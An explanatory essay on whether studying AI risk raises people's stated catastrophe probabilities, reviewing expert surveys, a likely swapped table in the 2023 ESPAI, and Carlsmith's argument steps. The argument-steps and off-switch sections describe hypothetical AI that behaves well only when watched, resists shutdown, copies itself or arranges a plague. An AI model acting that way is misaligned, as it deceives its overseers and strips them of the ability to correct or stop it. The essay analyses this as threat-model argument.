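# Time spent studying AI risk and the level of stated catastrophe probability

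## What is being compared, and the three explanations

Researchers, forecasters and company heads who discuss the dangers of advanced AI often give a number for the chance that it causes human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. This number is nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and AI risk, lists 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100% for the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. In several surveys, people who say they have thought more about AI risk, or who know its literature better, give more pessimistic answers. People disagree about what this pattern implies.

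The claim is usually put bluntly in debate: the more seriously people think about AI risk, the more pessimistic they become, so outsiders should lean towards the views of those who have thought about it longest. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, made a version of this argument and added that bias has less influence as a person takes in more evidence and argument.

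The usual reply is that people select themselves into the field. Few people spend ten years studying a danger they think is imaginary, so a poll of people who have studied AI risk that long will find them worried, whether or not the case for worry is strong. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared this to the philosophy of religion. Most specialists there are theists, and it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that most philosophers are.

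"Pessimistic" and "thought longest" can each be measured in several ways, some of which have little to do with each other. Yet both sides tend to treat the association as settled and argue only about its cause.

### What a stated probability is

A stated catastrophe probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely they think a catastrophe is. The event can happen at most once, so nobody can check the number against a track record of similar events. The number also doesn't have to come from a calculation. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, doubted that most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". Two people who feel much the same unease may give quite different percentages.

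The probabilities usually refer to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This includes a world where people survive but machines permanently make all the decisions. Some writers use a broader definition. MacAskill and a commenter, for example, argued over one percentage with different events in mind. The commenter had taken him to put the risk below 10%. MacAskill replied that his worked example used 20%, that his own figure was a little lower, and that it covered getting stuck in any future of almost no value, "not just extinction".

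Even in professional surveys, which use fixed questions, the wording seems to affect the answers. The main source of numbers from AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The survey randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first covered any such catastrophe caused by future AI advances, the second only those within 100 years, and the third only those that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI systems. The third outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median answer to the third question was 10%, against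 5% for the first. Because the questions were assigned at random, the difference is probably due to their wording.

The stated probability also depends on what the question assumes. All ESPAI respondents also answered a question that assumed the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Their answers show what they expect if HLMI arrives and leave out any doubt about whether it will.

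In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard the broad ESPAI question but told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone can consistently give very different answers to the two versions. For example, a person might see a 20% chance that development goes ahead unimpeded, and put the risk of catastrophe at 50% in that case and 2.5% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 12%, so they should write 50% on the Harvard form and 12% on the ESPAI one.

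"More worried about AI" has no fixed meaning until the event is specified, and changing the event can even reverse which group looks more pessimistic. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person chosen for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 70%. In a different panel in 2022, AI experts gave human extinction through AI by 2100 a 3% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.38%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) in the journal version of the ESPAI report. The panels were four years apart, so the comparison is loose.

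The same article cites an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. The low estimates came from people who had first seen example odds for other rare events.

For these reasons, comparing people who have studied AI risk with people who have not is useful mainly within a single survey, where both groups answered the same questions. Comparing a safety researcher's figure from a podcast with the ESPAI median mixes the effect of studying AI risk with differences in event, time span, condition and format.

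### Four stand-ins for time spent studying

Nobody has recorded how many hours researchers have spent reading about AI risk, so surveys use substitutes, most often a question about how much people have thought about it. *FAQ*, Grace's note on the ESPAI's methods, lists that survey's five possible answers with an example for each. The lowest, "very little", is for someone who cannot remember thinking about the topic, and the highest, "a great deal", is for someone with a particular interest in it. The second highest is "a lot", and its example, "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", describes having an opinion as much as having spent time on the subject.

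The ESPAI question also covers more than catastrophe. Its topic is the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines", so an economist of automation who has never read about extinction could honestly pick the top answer. Kestin and Soares asked more directly how much people had heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, on a scale up to "expert level". They warn that such self-ratings may not match what people know. They also asked this only after the event, when the past hour could have changed what people took "a moderate amount" to mean.

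Familiarity with concepts is a more specific measure. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 AI experts rate how well they knew four terms from the AI safety literature: the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably), scalable oversight (keeping control of systems more capable than their overseers), instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The ratings are still self-reports, since Field did not test the experts' knowledge. The list also favours people who know the safety literature's vocabulary. Someone who had spent years reading critics of these ideas without picking up the terms would score low, while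 someone who had spent a few evenings with safety researchers might score fairly high.

Field's participants rated their agreement with statements such as that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", so the outcome was not a probability here either, despite the paper's title. *The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless credits Field with showing that disagreement over p(doom) comes partly from experts' varying exposure to the key considerations of AI safety. That claim goes beyond the data, which measure agreement rather than probabilities and show a correlation rather than a cause.

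Occupation is easier to establish than how much someone has thought about AI risk or how familiar they are with it. A career in AI safety implies thousands of hours on the subject, but also an earlier decision to enter the field, and colleagues, a salary and a reputation that depend on it. Any of these could explain a gap between safety researchers and everyone else. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

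Researchers know what people heard and for how long only in a study with measured hours. Kestin and Soares gave their audience a talk of about 13 minutes by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that the danger is extreme, then about 35 minutes of moderated conversation with counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. This exposure was precisely measured but very short. An hour in a lecture hall is a poor model of five years in a field, and the people in the hall had chosen to come.

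None of the four is the same as experience in AI, since a professor with thirty years in machine learning may be a beginner in AI risk. People sometimes state the debating claim more loosely, saying that knowing more about *AI* raises the estimate, but the surveys give that version little support. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. In Field's sample, only 2% had little or no familiarity with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, while 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The participants most concerned about catastrophe were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms.

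### Three explanations of one pattern

Suppose a hundred people first hear about AI risk, and half put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If only the people at 20% go on to study it, the veterans will average 20% even though nobody has changed their mind. If all hundred go on to study it, and studying it raises each person's estimate by nine points, the veterans will also average 20%. A survey comparing beginners with veterans on a single day would show averages of 11% and 20% in both cases.

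According to the *learning explanation*, studying AI risk leads people to raise their estimates because they encounter arguments and evidence they had not considered and find them convincing.

The *self-selection explanation* is that people who already give high estimates are more likely to take up the subject and stay with it than people who give low ones. This explanation doesn't require that studying the subject changes anyone's estimate.

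On the *socialization explanation*, people who study AI risk spend time among worried people, and newcomers adopt their views through trust, the wish to belong, or career incentives. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a similar concern. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) lists "community epistemic problems" among the reasons for unease about very high estimates. It also lists selection in which arguments people discover and pass on. This second concern does not fit neatly under any one explanation, since a reader may weigh every argument fairly and still have met a lopsided set of them.

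Telling the explanations apart requires measuring within-person change, the difference between one person's earlier and later estimates. Group averages can't separate them, because the group's membership changes. At the Harvard event, 129 people filled in the form beforehand and 113 afterwards, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people who had done both, so they based their main analysis on those. Comparing all 129 with all 113 would have mixed changes of mind with attrition, the loss of people from a group over time, and with the arrival of people who had skipped the first form.

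If learning contributes to the gap, a person's estimate should rise with study even when the person studies alone. It should rise most when the arguments are new to the reader, and a good counterargument should lower it again. If self-selection explains the whole gap, the gap should already exist on the first day of study, and people who study should on average change their estimates no more than people who don't study over the same months. The comparison with people who did not study is necessary because news of AI progress can raise everyone's estimate at once.

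Socialization also implies that a person's estimate will change, but the change should depend on who they spend time with. Newcomers' estimates should move towards the group's typical figure, falling if they started above it. Someone who reads alone should hardly change their estimate, and someone who joins a group of sceptics should become less worried. A rise in people's estimates after a course or talk therefore counts against pure self-selection, but it is consistent with both learning and socialization, since most courses and talks provide both arguments and contact with worried people.

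All three explanations can apply to the same person. A mildly worried student might join a reading group because of that worry, find some of the papers convincing, and also be swayed by the confidence of friends made there. The explanations can also interact in ways that are hard to detect with before-and-after measurements. If a hundred people read an introductory article and only the twenty it persuades go on to read a second, an argument changed the minds of all twenty. They are still a poor guide to how the other eighty would have responded to the rest of the literature.

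## What surveys of AI researchers show

The 2023 round of the ESPAI, with 2,778 participants, is also the main evidence on how answers vary with the amount of thought respondents had given the subject. The appendix to both the preprint (January 2024) and the journal version (October 2025) compares respondents who had thought a lot about it with those who had thought little. The two groups differ only slightly on most measures. One table shows a huge difference, but its figures conflict with the rest of the survey and are probably a mistake.

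### Past thought in the 2023 survey

Only 10.3% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, the top answer. The team combined these respondents with everyone who had answered "a lot", which made a group of 1,113, and compared this group with the 621 who had answered "very little" or "a little". They left out those who had answered "a moderate amount".

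The 10.3% come to about 280 people, so roughly three-quarters of the group of 1,113 answered "a lot", which could mean only that they had views of their own. The comparison is therefore mostly between researchers with an opinion on the subject and researchers who have barely considered it. People who have spent years on AI risk are at most a small part of those compared.

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. Medians can exaggerate a difference of this kind because people like to answer in round numbers, so a change in a few answers in the middle can move the median from 5% to nearly 10%.

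The median answer to the extinction question was twice as high under one wording as under another, although the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more differed by only four percentage points. Among respondents who saw the broadest wording, the median was 5%, and 47% put the chance at 10% or more. Among those who saw the wording about losing control of AI, the median was 10%, and 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

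Answers also varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. On the broadest wording, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The median was 10% for people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for both Europe and North America, a gap at least as large as the one associated with past thought about AI risk. Grace and colleagues compare the groups one characteristic at a time, without holding the others constant. Part of the gap between 9% and 5% could therefore reflect other differences between people who think about AI risk and people who don't.

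The gap disappears on the survey's other question about catastrophe, which covers long-run outcomes if HLMI arrives. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Those who had thought more gave a slightly higher probability to an outcome that is bad on balance (15% against 12%), but also a higher median probability to the best outcome (15% against 10%).

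More years spent in AI research, as opposed to thinking about its dangers, are weakly associated with lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The results page for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more.

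Grace and colleagues write that it is "not clear how to interpret" the comparison, and they do not claim that thinking about the subject raises anyone's estimate. More thought presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think a lot about AI "because they are concerned", in which case the concern came before the thinking.

### A table that conflicts with the rest of the survey

A table in the same appendix shows much larger differences. Of the people who had thought more, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. For an extremely good outcome, the figures were 41% and 68%. If these numbers were right, they would be by far the best survey evidence that more thought is associated with more pessimism. Grace and colleagues repeat the preprint's figures unchanged in the journal version, where they describe the difference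 as substantial in the caption.

The percentages are incompatible with the medians in the next table of the appendix. A median is the middle answer, so if 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the table gives 5%. For extremely good outcomes, the table gives a median of 15%, which is impossible if only 41% of the group answered above 10%.

The two tables may conflict because they divide the respondents differently. The table of medians labels its groups only as "having thought more" and "having thought less". But that would not explain why the percentages also conflict with the survey's overall total. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that 37.8% of the 2,704 people who answered the question, or about 1,022, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. According to the table of percentages, about 790 of them had thought a lot about the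 subject and about 211 had thought little. That leaves only about 21 of the roughly 970 people in the middle group, or 2%.

According to the table, high estimates were fairly common among people who had hardly considered the subject, almost unknown among those who had considered it a moderate amount, and very common among those who had considered it a lot. That pattern is hard to believe, but the figures would be consistent if someone had accidentally swapped the two for the group that had thought more. In that case, 71% of this group would have given a high probability to an *extremely good* outcome and 41% to an *extremely bad* one.

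The table below shows what each version implies for the worst outcome. The percentages for the middle group are the values needed to match the overall total, not published figures.

| Past thought | Respondents | High estimate, as printed | High estimate, with the figures exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little or a little | 621 | 34% | 34% |
| A moderate amount | about 970 | about 2% | about 37% |
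| A lot or a great deal | 1,113 | 71% | 41% |
| Everyone | 2,704 | 38% | 38% |

With the figures exchanged, the share rises gently from 34% to 37% to 41%, and the group that had thought more can have medians of 5% for the worst outcome and 15% for the best. This reading also requires "greater than 10%" in the table to mean "10% or more". Otherwise, the 68% of low-thought respondents who gave an extremely good outcome a probability in that range would conflict with that group's median of exactly 10%. The assumption is small, since Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same result elsewhere in the preprint.

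The exchange is an inference, and another error, such as a wrong group size, could also have caused the conflict. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised responses online. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also includes the source data and open-source code. Anyone can settle the matter by recomputing the table from the responses.

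In a later FAQ on the survey's methods, Grace writes that respondents who had given the subject a lot or a great deal of thought "give similar and somewhat higher numbers than those who have thought less". This description fits the smaller gap better, since few people would call 71% and 34% similar.

The correction also affects an argument in the paper. If seeing example odds for other rare events can drastically lower college graduates' estimates, it might lower AI researchers' estimates too. Grace and colleagues reply that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave extremely bad outcomes higher probabilities. With the figures swapped, this reply is weaker but still holds, because practice at least doesn't seem to go with much lower estimates.

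### Who answered the survey

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If worried researchers were more willing to respond, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid each participant $50. Grace also points out that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median extinction probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so people with a long-standing interest in AI risk cannot account for the overall median.

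This is a good defence of the overall median, but not of the comparison between the two groups. Views about AI risk probably affect participation most among people who already have such views, and these people are concentrated in the group that had thought more. Grace thinks AI safety researchers probably responded at a higher rate than others, and reports that a handful wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Some critics stayed away. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Both behaviours would make the people who had thought more look more worried than they are.

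A small difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers could produce the whole gap. Suppose that in both groups, 34% of all AI researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The survey would still find 41% among those who had thought more if the worried people in that group were about 1.35 times as likely to respond as the unworried.

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called it implausible that worried researchers were two or three times as likely to respond as others. But some demographic groups had been about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, and Christiano thought a bias of roughly that size was realistic. Such a bias would change little about the finding he was defending, that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, but it is more than enough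 to create a gap of seven percentage points between two groups.

Another commenter on Grace's post, Joshua Blake, suspected that many people who answered 5% meant something like "small chance, don't know". If so, the 5% median among people who had thought little may be partly a placeholder, unlike the 9% estimate it is compared with. Blake also regretted that the survey had not asked how much work respondents had done on AI safety, which would have given a clearer picture than asking how much thought they had given the subject.

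Christiano's impression was that machine-learning researchers who have considered the issue in detail are, if anything, "somewhat more concerned" than the survey's respondents. This agrees with the direction of the ESPAI result, but it is based on one person's experience of colleagues, who in an alignment researcher's case are not a random sample of the field.

### Familiarity with the safety literature

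Field surveyed 111 AI experts, far fewer than the ESPAI did, and examined how their familiarity with four safety terms related to their agreement with statements about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

In the result closest to this question, experts who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. If all 111 experts answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to about −0.40, which is consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a moderate one. Field nevertheless concludes that unfamiliarity with safety concepts "strongly correlated"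 with lower assessments of the risk.

Other comparisons in the survey look more impressive but rest on small groups. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Fewer than a quarter of the experts, about 25 people, knew each term at least fairly well, so the 15% is about four people. Field also paired several terms with several statements and found significant correlations for only some pairs.

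A more serious problem is that a few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They make up 9.3% of the sample, which may be only seven or eight people. Field's percentages for the four occupational groups fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, and 9.3% of 86 is eight. The safety researchers' average ratings for all nine statements also match multiples of one-seventh after rounding, as they would if seven people had answered.

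These few people agreed much less than everyone else that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Their average was about one and a half standard deviations below that of the rest of the sample.

Field's safety researchers could account for most of the correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity with instrumental convergence made no difference among the other experts. When one group stands apart on two measures that are unrelated within each group, the overall correlation has a size of *p*(1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*, where *p* is the group's share of the sample and *a* and *b* are its distances from everyone else on the two measures, in standard deviations. The safety researchers make up about 9% of the sample and are about 1.5 standard deviations from the other experts on the statement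 about overstated risks. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations ahead in familiarity with instrumental convergence, which is plausible for a term from their own field, the formula gives 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 0.18.

These seven people probably don't account for every difference in the survey. Their average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, then about four of the other 18 or so experts who knew it well agreed with the statement. That is a little over 20%, still well below the 41% among experts less familiar with the term. The difference might be real, but 18 people are too few to show it.

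Researchers can also share the worry without knowing the vocabulary. Most of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the idea the term describes. And 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The data fit the reverse equally well, since researchers who find the idea far-fetched have little reason to learn its terminology.

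### Other rounds and other surveys

A strong association between time spent studying AI risk and stated catastrophe probability should appear across surveys, but hardly anyone has published the comparison. The 2022 ESPAI had 738 respondents, and the median probability they gave an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it none. The results page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), compares many of these answers with those from 2016 but does not break them down by how much thought respondents had given the subject.

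For the 2022 round, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a similar 2019 survey, to compare the same people's answers over time. Combined with a question about how much respondents had thought about AI risk, this comparison would be more useful than a breakdown, because it could show whether researchers who had thought more about the risk in the meantime had also raised their estimates. The results page does not include the comparison.

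AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 round seems to be the only one with separate published figures for people who had thought more and people who had thought less.

Surveys by other teams mostly asked different questions. In their review of this work, Grace and colleagues mention the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. They also mention a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of whom found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The review doesn't break down either result by how much respondents had thought or read about the subject.

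The review includes one comparison between specialists, from a 2022 forecasting study. Fifteen experts on existential risk in general gave a median probability of 4.75% for extinction through AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 95% confidence intervals that Grace and colleagues report, 1.9% to 14% and 0.49% to 10% respectively, overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

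In the Harvard audience, people's prior exposure to the arguments did not predict the estimates they gave before the event, which is a small piece of evidence against the association.

### How large the association is

The best estimate for AI researchers in general comes from the 2023 ESPAI, after swapping two figures that may have been switched in its table. With the swap, 41% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The correlation between being in the high-thought group and giving a high estimate is then about 0.07. It would be about 0.36 with the figures as printed, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the table is wrong.

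A correlation of 0.07 is very small. Of the researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance. The gap of seven percentage points is still larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points. Differences in who chose to respond are a more likely source of error than chance.

Among people with a serious interest in the subject, the association could also be stronger than the survey shows. A rough self-rating is a noisy measure of how much someone has thought about the subject, and such noise usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Combining "a lot" with "a great deal" may obscure the association further. Suppose that 60% of the 280 people who answered "a great deal" put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, but only 35% of those who answered "a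 lot" did. The combined figure would still be 41%. In that case, thinking about the subject would make almost no difference until people had their own views, but further thought would make a large difference. A breakdown of the public data by all five answers would show whether this is so.

Field's results are compatible with such a pattern, since the only large difference in that survey is between safety researchers and everyone else. The difference is too large to attribute to chance alone, even with so few safety researchers, but most of them came from a single programme and all had chosen to work on the problem. The association is therefore large only where self-selection is also likely to be strongest. Among other AI researchers it is probably real, but so small that a modest difference in who answered the survey could explain all of it.

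## The case that study changes minds through the arguments

Supporters of the learning explanation would expect only a small gap among AI researchers in general. They hold that thinking about AI risk changes a person's estimate only if it includes the arguments for catastrophe, and that many researchers have never come across those arguments. The unfamiliarity with safety terms in Field's survey suggests this.

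The conclusion also sounds absurd to people who hear it without the reasoning. In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls first hearing about the subject at a picnic in 2013, laughing, and asking whether this was like the film *I, Robot*. After talking to more people and reading *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he still had questions but took the argument seriously. If the learning explanation is right, many people who study AI risk go through something similar. But the essay also raises a puzzle for this explanation, because a person who reasons consistently shouldn't be able to expect such a change.

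### The steps of the argument

Carlsmith set out the case for catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
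| There are strong incentives to build and use these systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This continues until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

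The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The third step is probably the least obvious to a newcomer. A system that behaves well only while people are watching may pass the same behavioral tests as one that is safe in every situation, and it may be easier to build. Someone used to other technologies may well expect faults to show up in testing.

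People who know the steps can still reach different probabilities. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Carlsmith's estimate was 5%. The institute's statement assumes that someone builds the system, but that explains little of the difference, because Carlsmith's estimate would have risen to only 8% if he had taken his first step for granted.

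The way a writer divides up the argument can affect a reader's estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that Carlsmith's breakdown might bias readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith had asked whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thought it more natural to ask whether humanity would reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A reader who gives 80% to every step of a six-step argument will put the risk at 26% if catastrophe requires all six steps, but at 74% if safety requires all six.

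### The off-switch objection

One of the first objections people raise is that humans can always switch a dangerous AI off. Field based the survey's statements on common objections from researcher Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts. Overall, 35% of the experts surveyed agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named this belief.

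The objection is sensible, because AI systems run on computers that people own, and an operator who notices a fault can cut the power.

The usual reply is that a capable planner would take the switch into account. A system can rarely achieve any goal while it is off, so if it makes plans and understands its situation, it has a reason to prevent shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike humans. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to stop it.

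Such an agent might behave well until the switch no longer mattered. A review in The Spectator describes some ways Yudkowsky and Soares think this could happen. A superintelligence might copy itself everywhere, or email a laboratory instructions and payment to make a plague that only the superintelligence could cure.

The objection holds only if operators notice the problem in time and the system stays where they can reach it. Someone who had never questioned these assumptions has good reason to raise their estimate after hearing the reply.

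But the reply also depends on assumptions, including that the system's goals reach far enough into the future for shutdown to matter. A system whose only goal is to finish today's translation loses little if someone turns it off tonight. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals would seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

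Developers may also be able to train systems to accept shutdown. Writers on AI risk sometimes compare humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI systems. A system with a reason to avoid shutdown could still try and fail.

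Carlsmith's probabilities can show how far each round of this exchange might move an estimate. A reader might accept all of them except the fifth. She trusts the off switch, so she gives only a 5% chance, instead of 40%, that harmful power-seeking would end with humanity permanently losing power. Her overall estimate is 0.6%. She finds the reply convincing and adopts the 40%, which raises her estimate to 5%. After reading the counter-reply, she decides that systems that don't seek power are easier to build than she had thought, so she lowers the third probability from 40% to 10%, and her estimate falls to 1.3%.

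Each change was an honest response to an argument. She is more worried than when she began, but much less worried than if she had stopped after the reply. Another reader might have started at 5% because she already assumed that a clever machine would want to survive. The same counter-reply would lower her estimate to 1.3%, so study would make her less worried.

The arguments also change over time. In 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replaced its 2022 introduction to AI risk with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours explains in a forum post that the old article made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one also includes recent empirical evidence. People who studied AI risk in 2025 may therefore have encountered quite different reasons for worry from those who studied it in 2022.

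### Learning and one-sided persuasion

If a person's estimate rises after months of reading, the reading may well have caused the change, but it hasn't necessarily brought the estimate closer to the truth. A juror who hears only the prosecution will also become more confident of guilt, and each of the juror's reasons may be sound.

A reader's learning tracks the truth if she would have reached a different estimate had the danger not been real. One-sided persuasion would have led her to much the same estimate either way.

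Suppose a reader who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% comes across five independent arguments for it, each twice as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds should double five times, from 1:19 to 32:19, which is a probability of about 63%. But if capable, worried people would have written five equally convincing arguments whether or not the danger was real, finding them is no evidence of danger, and the same reading should leave her at 5%.

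Checking whether arguments withstand the best objections is better than counting the arguments, but someone studying AI risk first has to find those objections. The arguments she can find also depend on who chose to write about the subject.

Criticism is easy to find. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links to critiques by Carlsmith, by MacAskill and by three writers who called theirs *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. But a newcomer may first meet an objection in a text by someone who rejects it. MIRI, for example, helped put together online resources for the book that answer common questions chapter by chapter. Such answers can be fair and well informed, but a person who reads only them is in the same position as the imaginary reader at 5%, who had not yet heard the counter-reply. Someone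 who reads only critics likewise misses the replies to them.

A reader can also make the evidence one-sided by holding worrying and reassuring arguments to different standards. Carlsmith remembers overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical ones for comfort. If someone follows that policy, an experiment can raise their estimate but never lower it. Even a balanced reading list would then tend to make them more worried.

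### Why nobody should expect to become more worried on average

If study raises estimates because the arguments are good, a newcomer might reasonably expect it to raise hers too. In his essay, Carlsmith explains why it is a mistake to expect this and still leave one's estimate unchanged.

The essay relies on a standard result in probability theory. A coherent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is. If *E* is some piece of evidence she may or may not find, then

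P(catastrophe) = P(*E*) × P(catastrophe given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(catastrophe given not *E*).

A person's current probability is a weighted average of the two probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is guilty should be convinced today.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but thinks a year of study would be 70% likely to raise her estimate to 10% is being inconsistent. Even if the year would otherwise lower her estimate to zero, her expected later estimate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0%, or 7%. If it would otherwise leave her at a more realistic 3%, the average is 7.9%. To stay at 5%, she would then have to lower the chance of reaching 10% from 70% to about 29%.

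In general, she should give at most a 1/*x* chance to her estimate rising to *x* times its current level. A doubling can be at most 50% likely and a tenfold rise at most 10% likely, because otherwise the rise alone would push the average of her possible future estimates above her present one. Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, though he has also doubted that such estimates make sense. Carlsmith points out that someone with this estimate should give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of catastrophe, so someone at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

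The rule restricts the average change, but the direction of a change can be quite predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace, who leads the ESPAI. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign to that effect after the first mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She should be 80% confident that she won't see the sign, in which case her estimate will rise, but only to 10%. In the other 20% of cases it falls to zero, which keeps the average at 8%.

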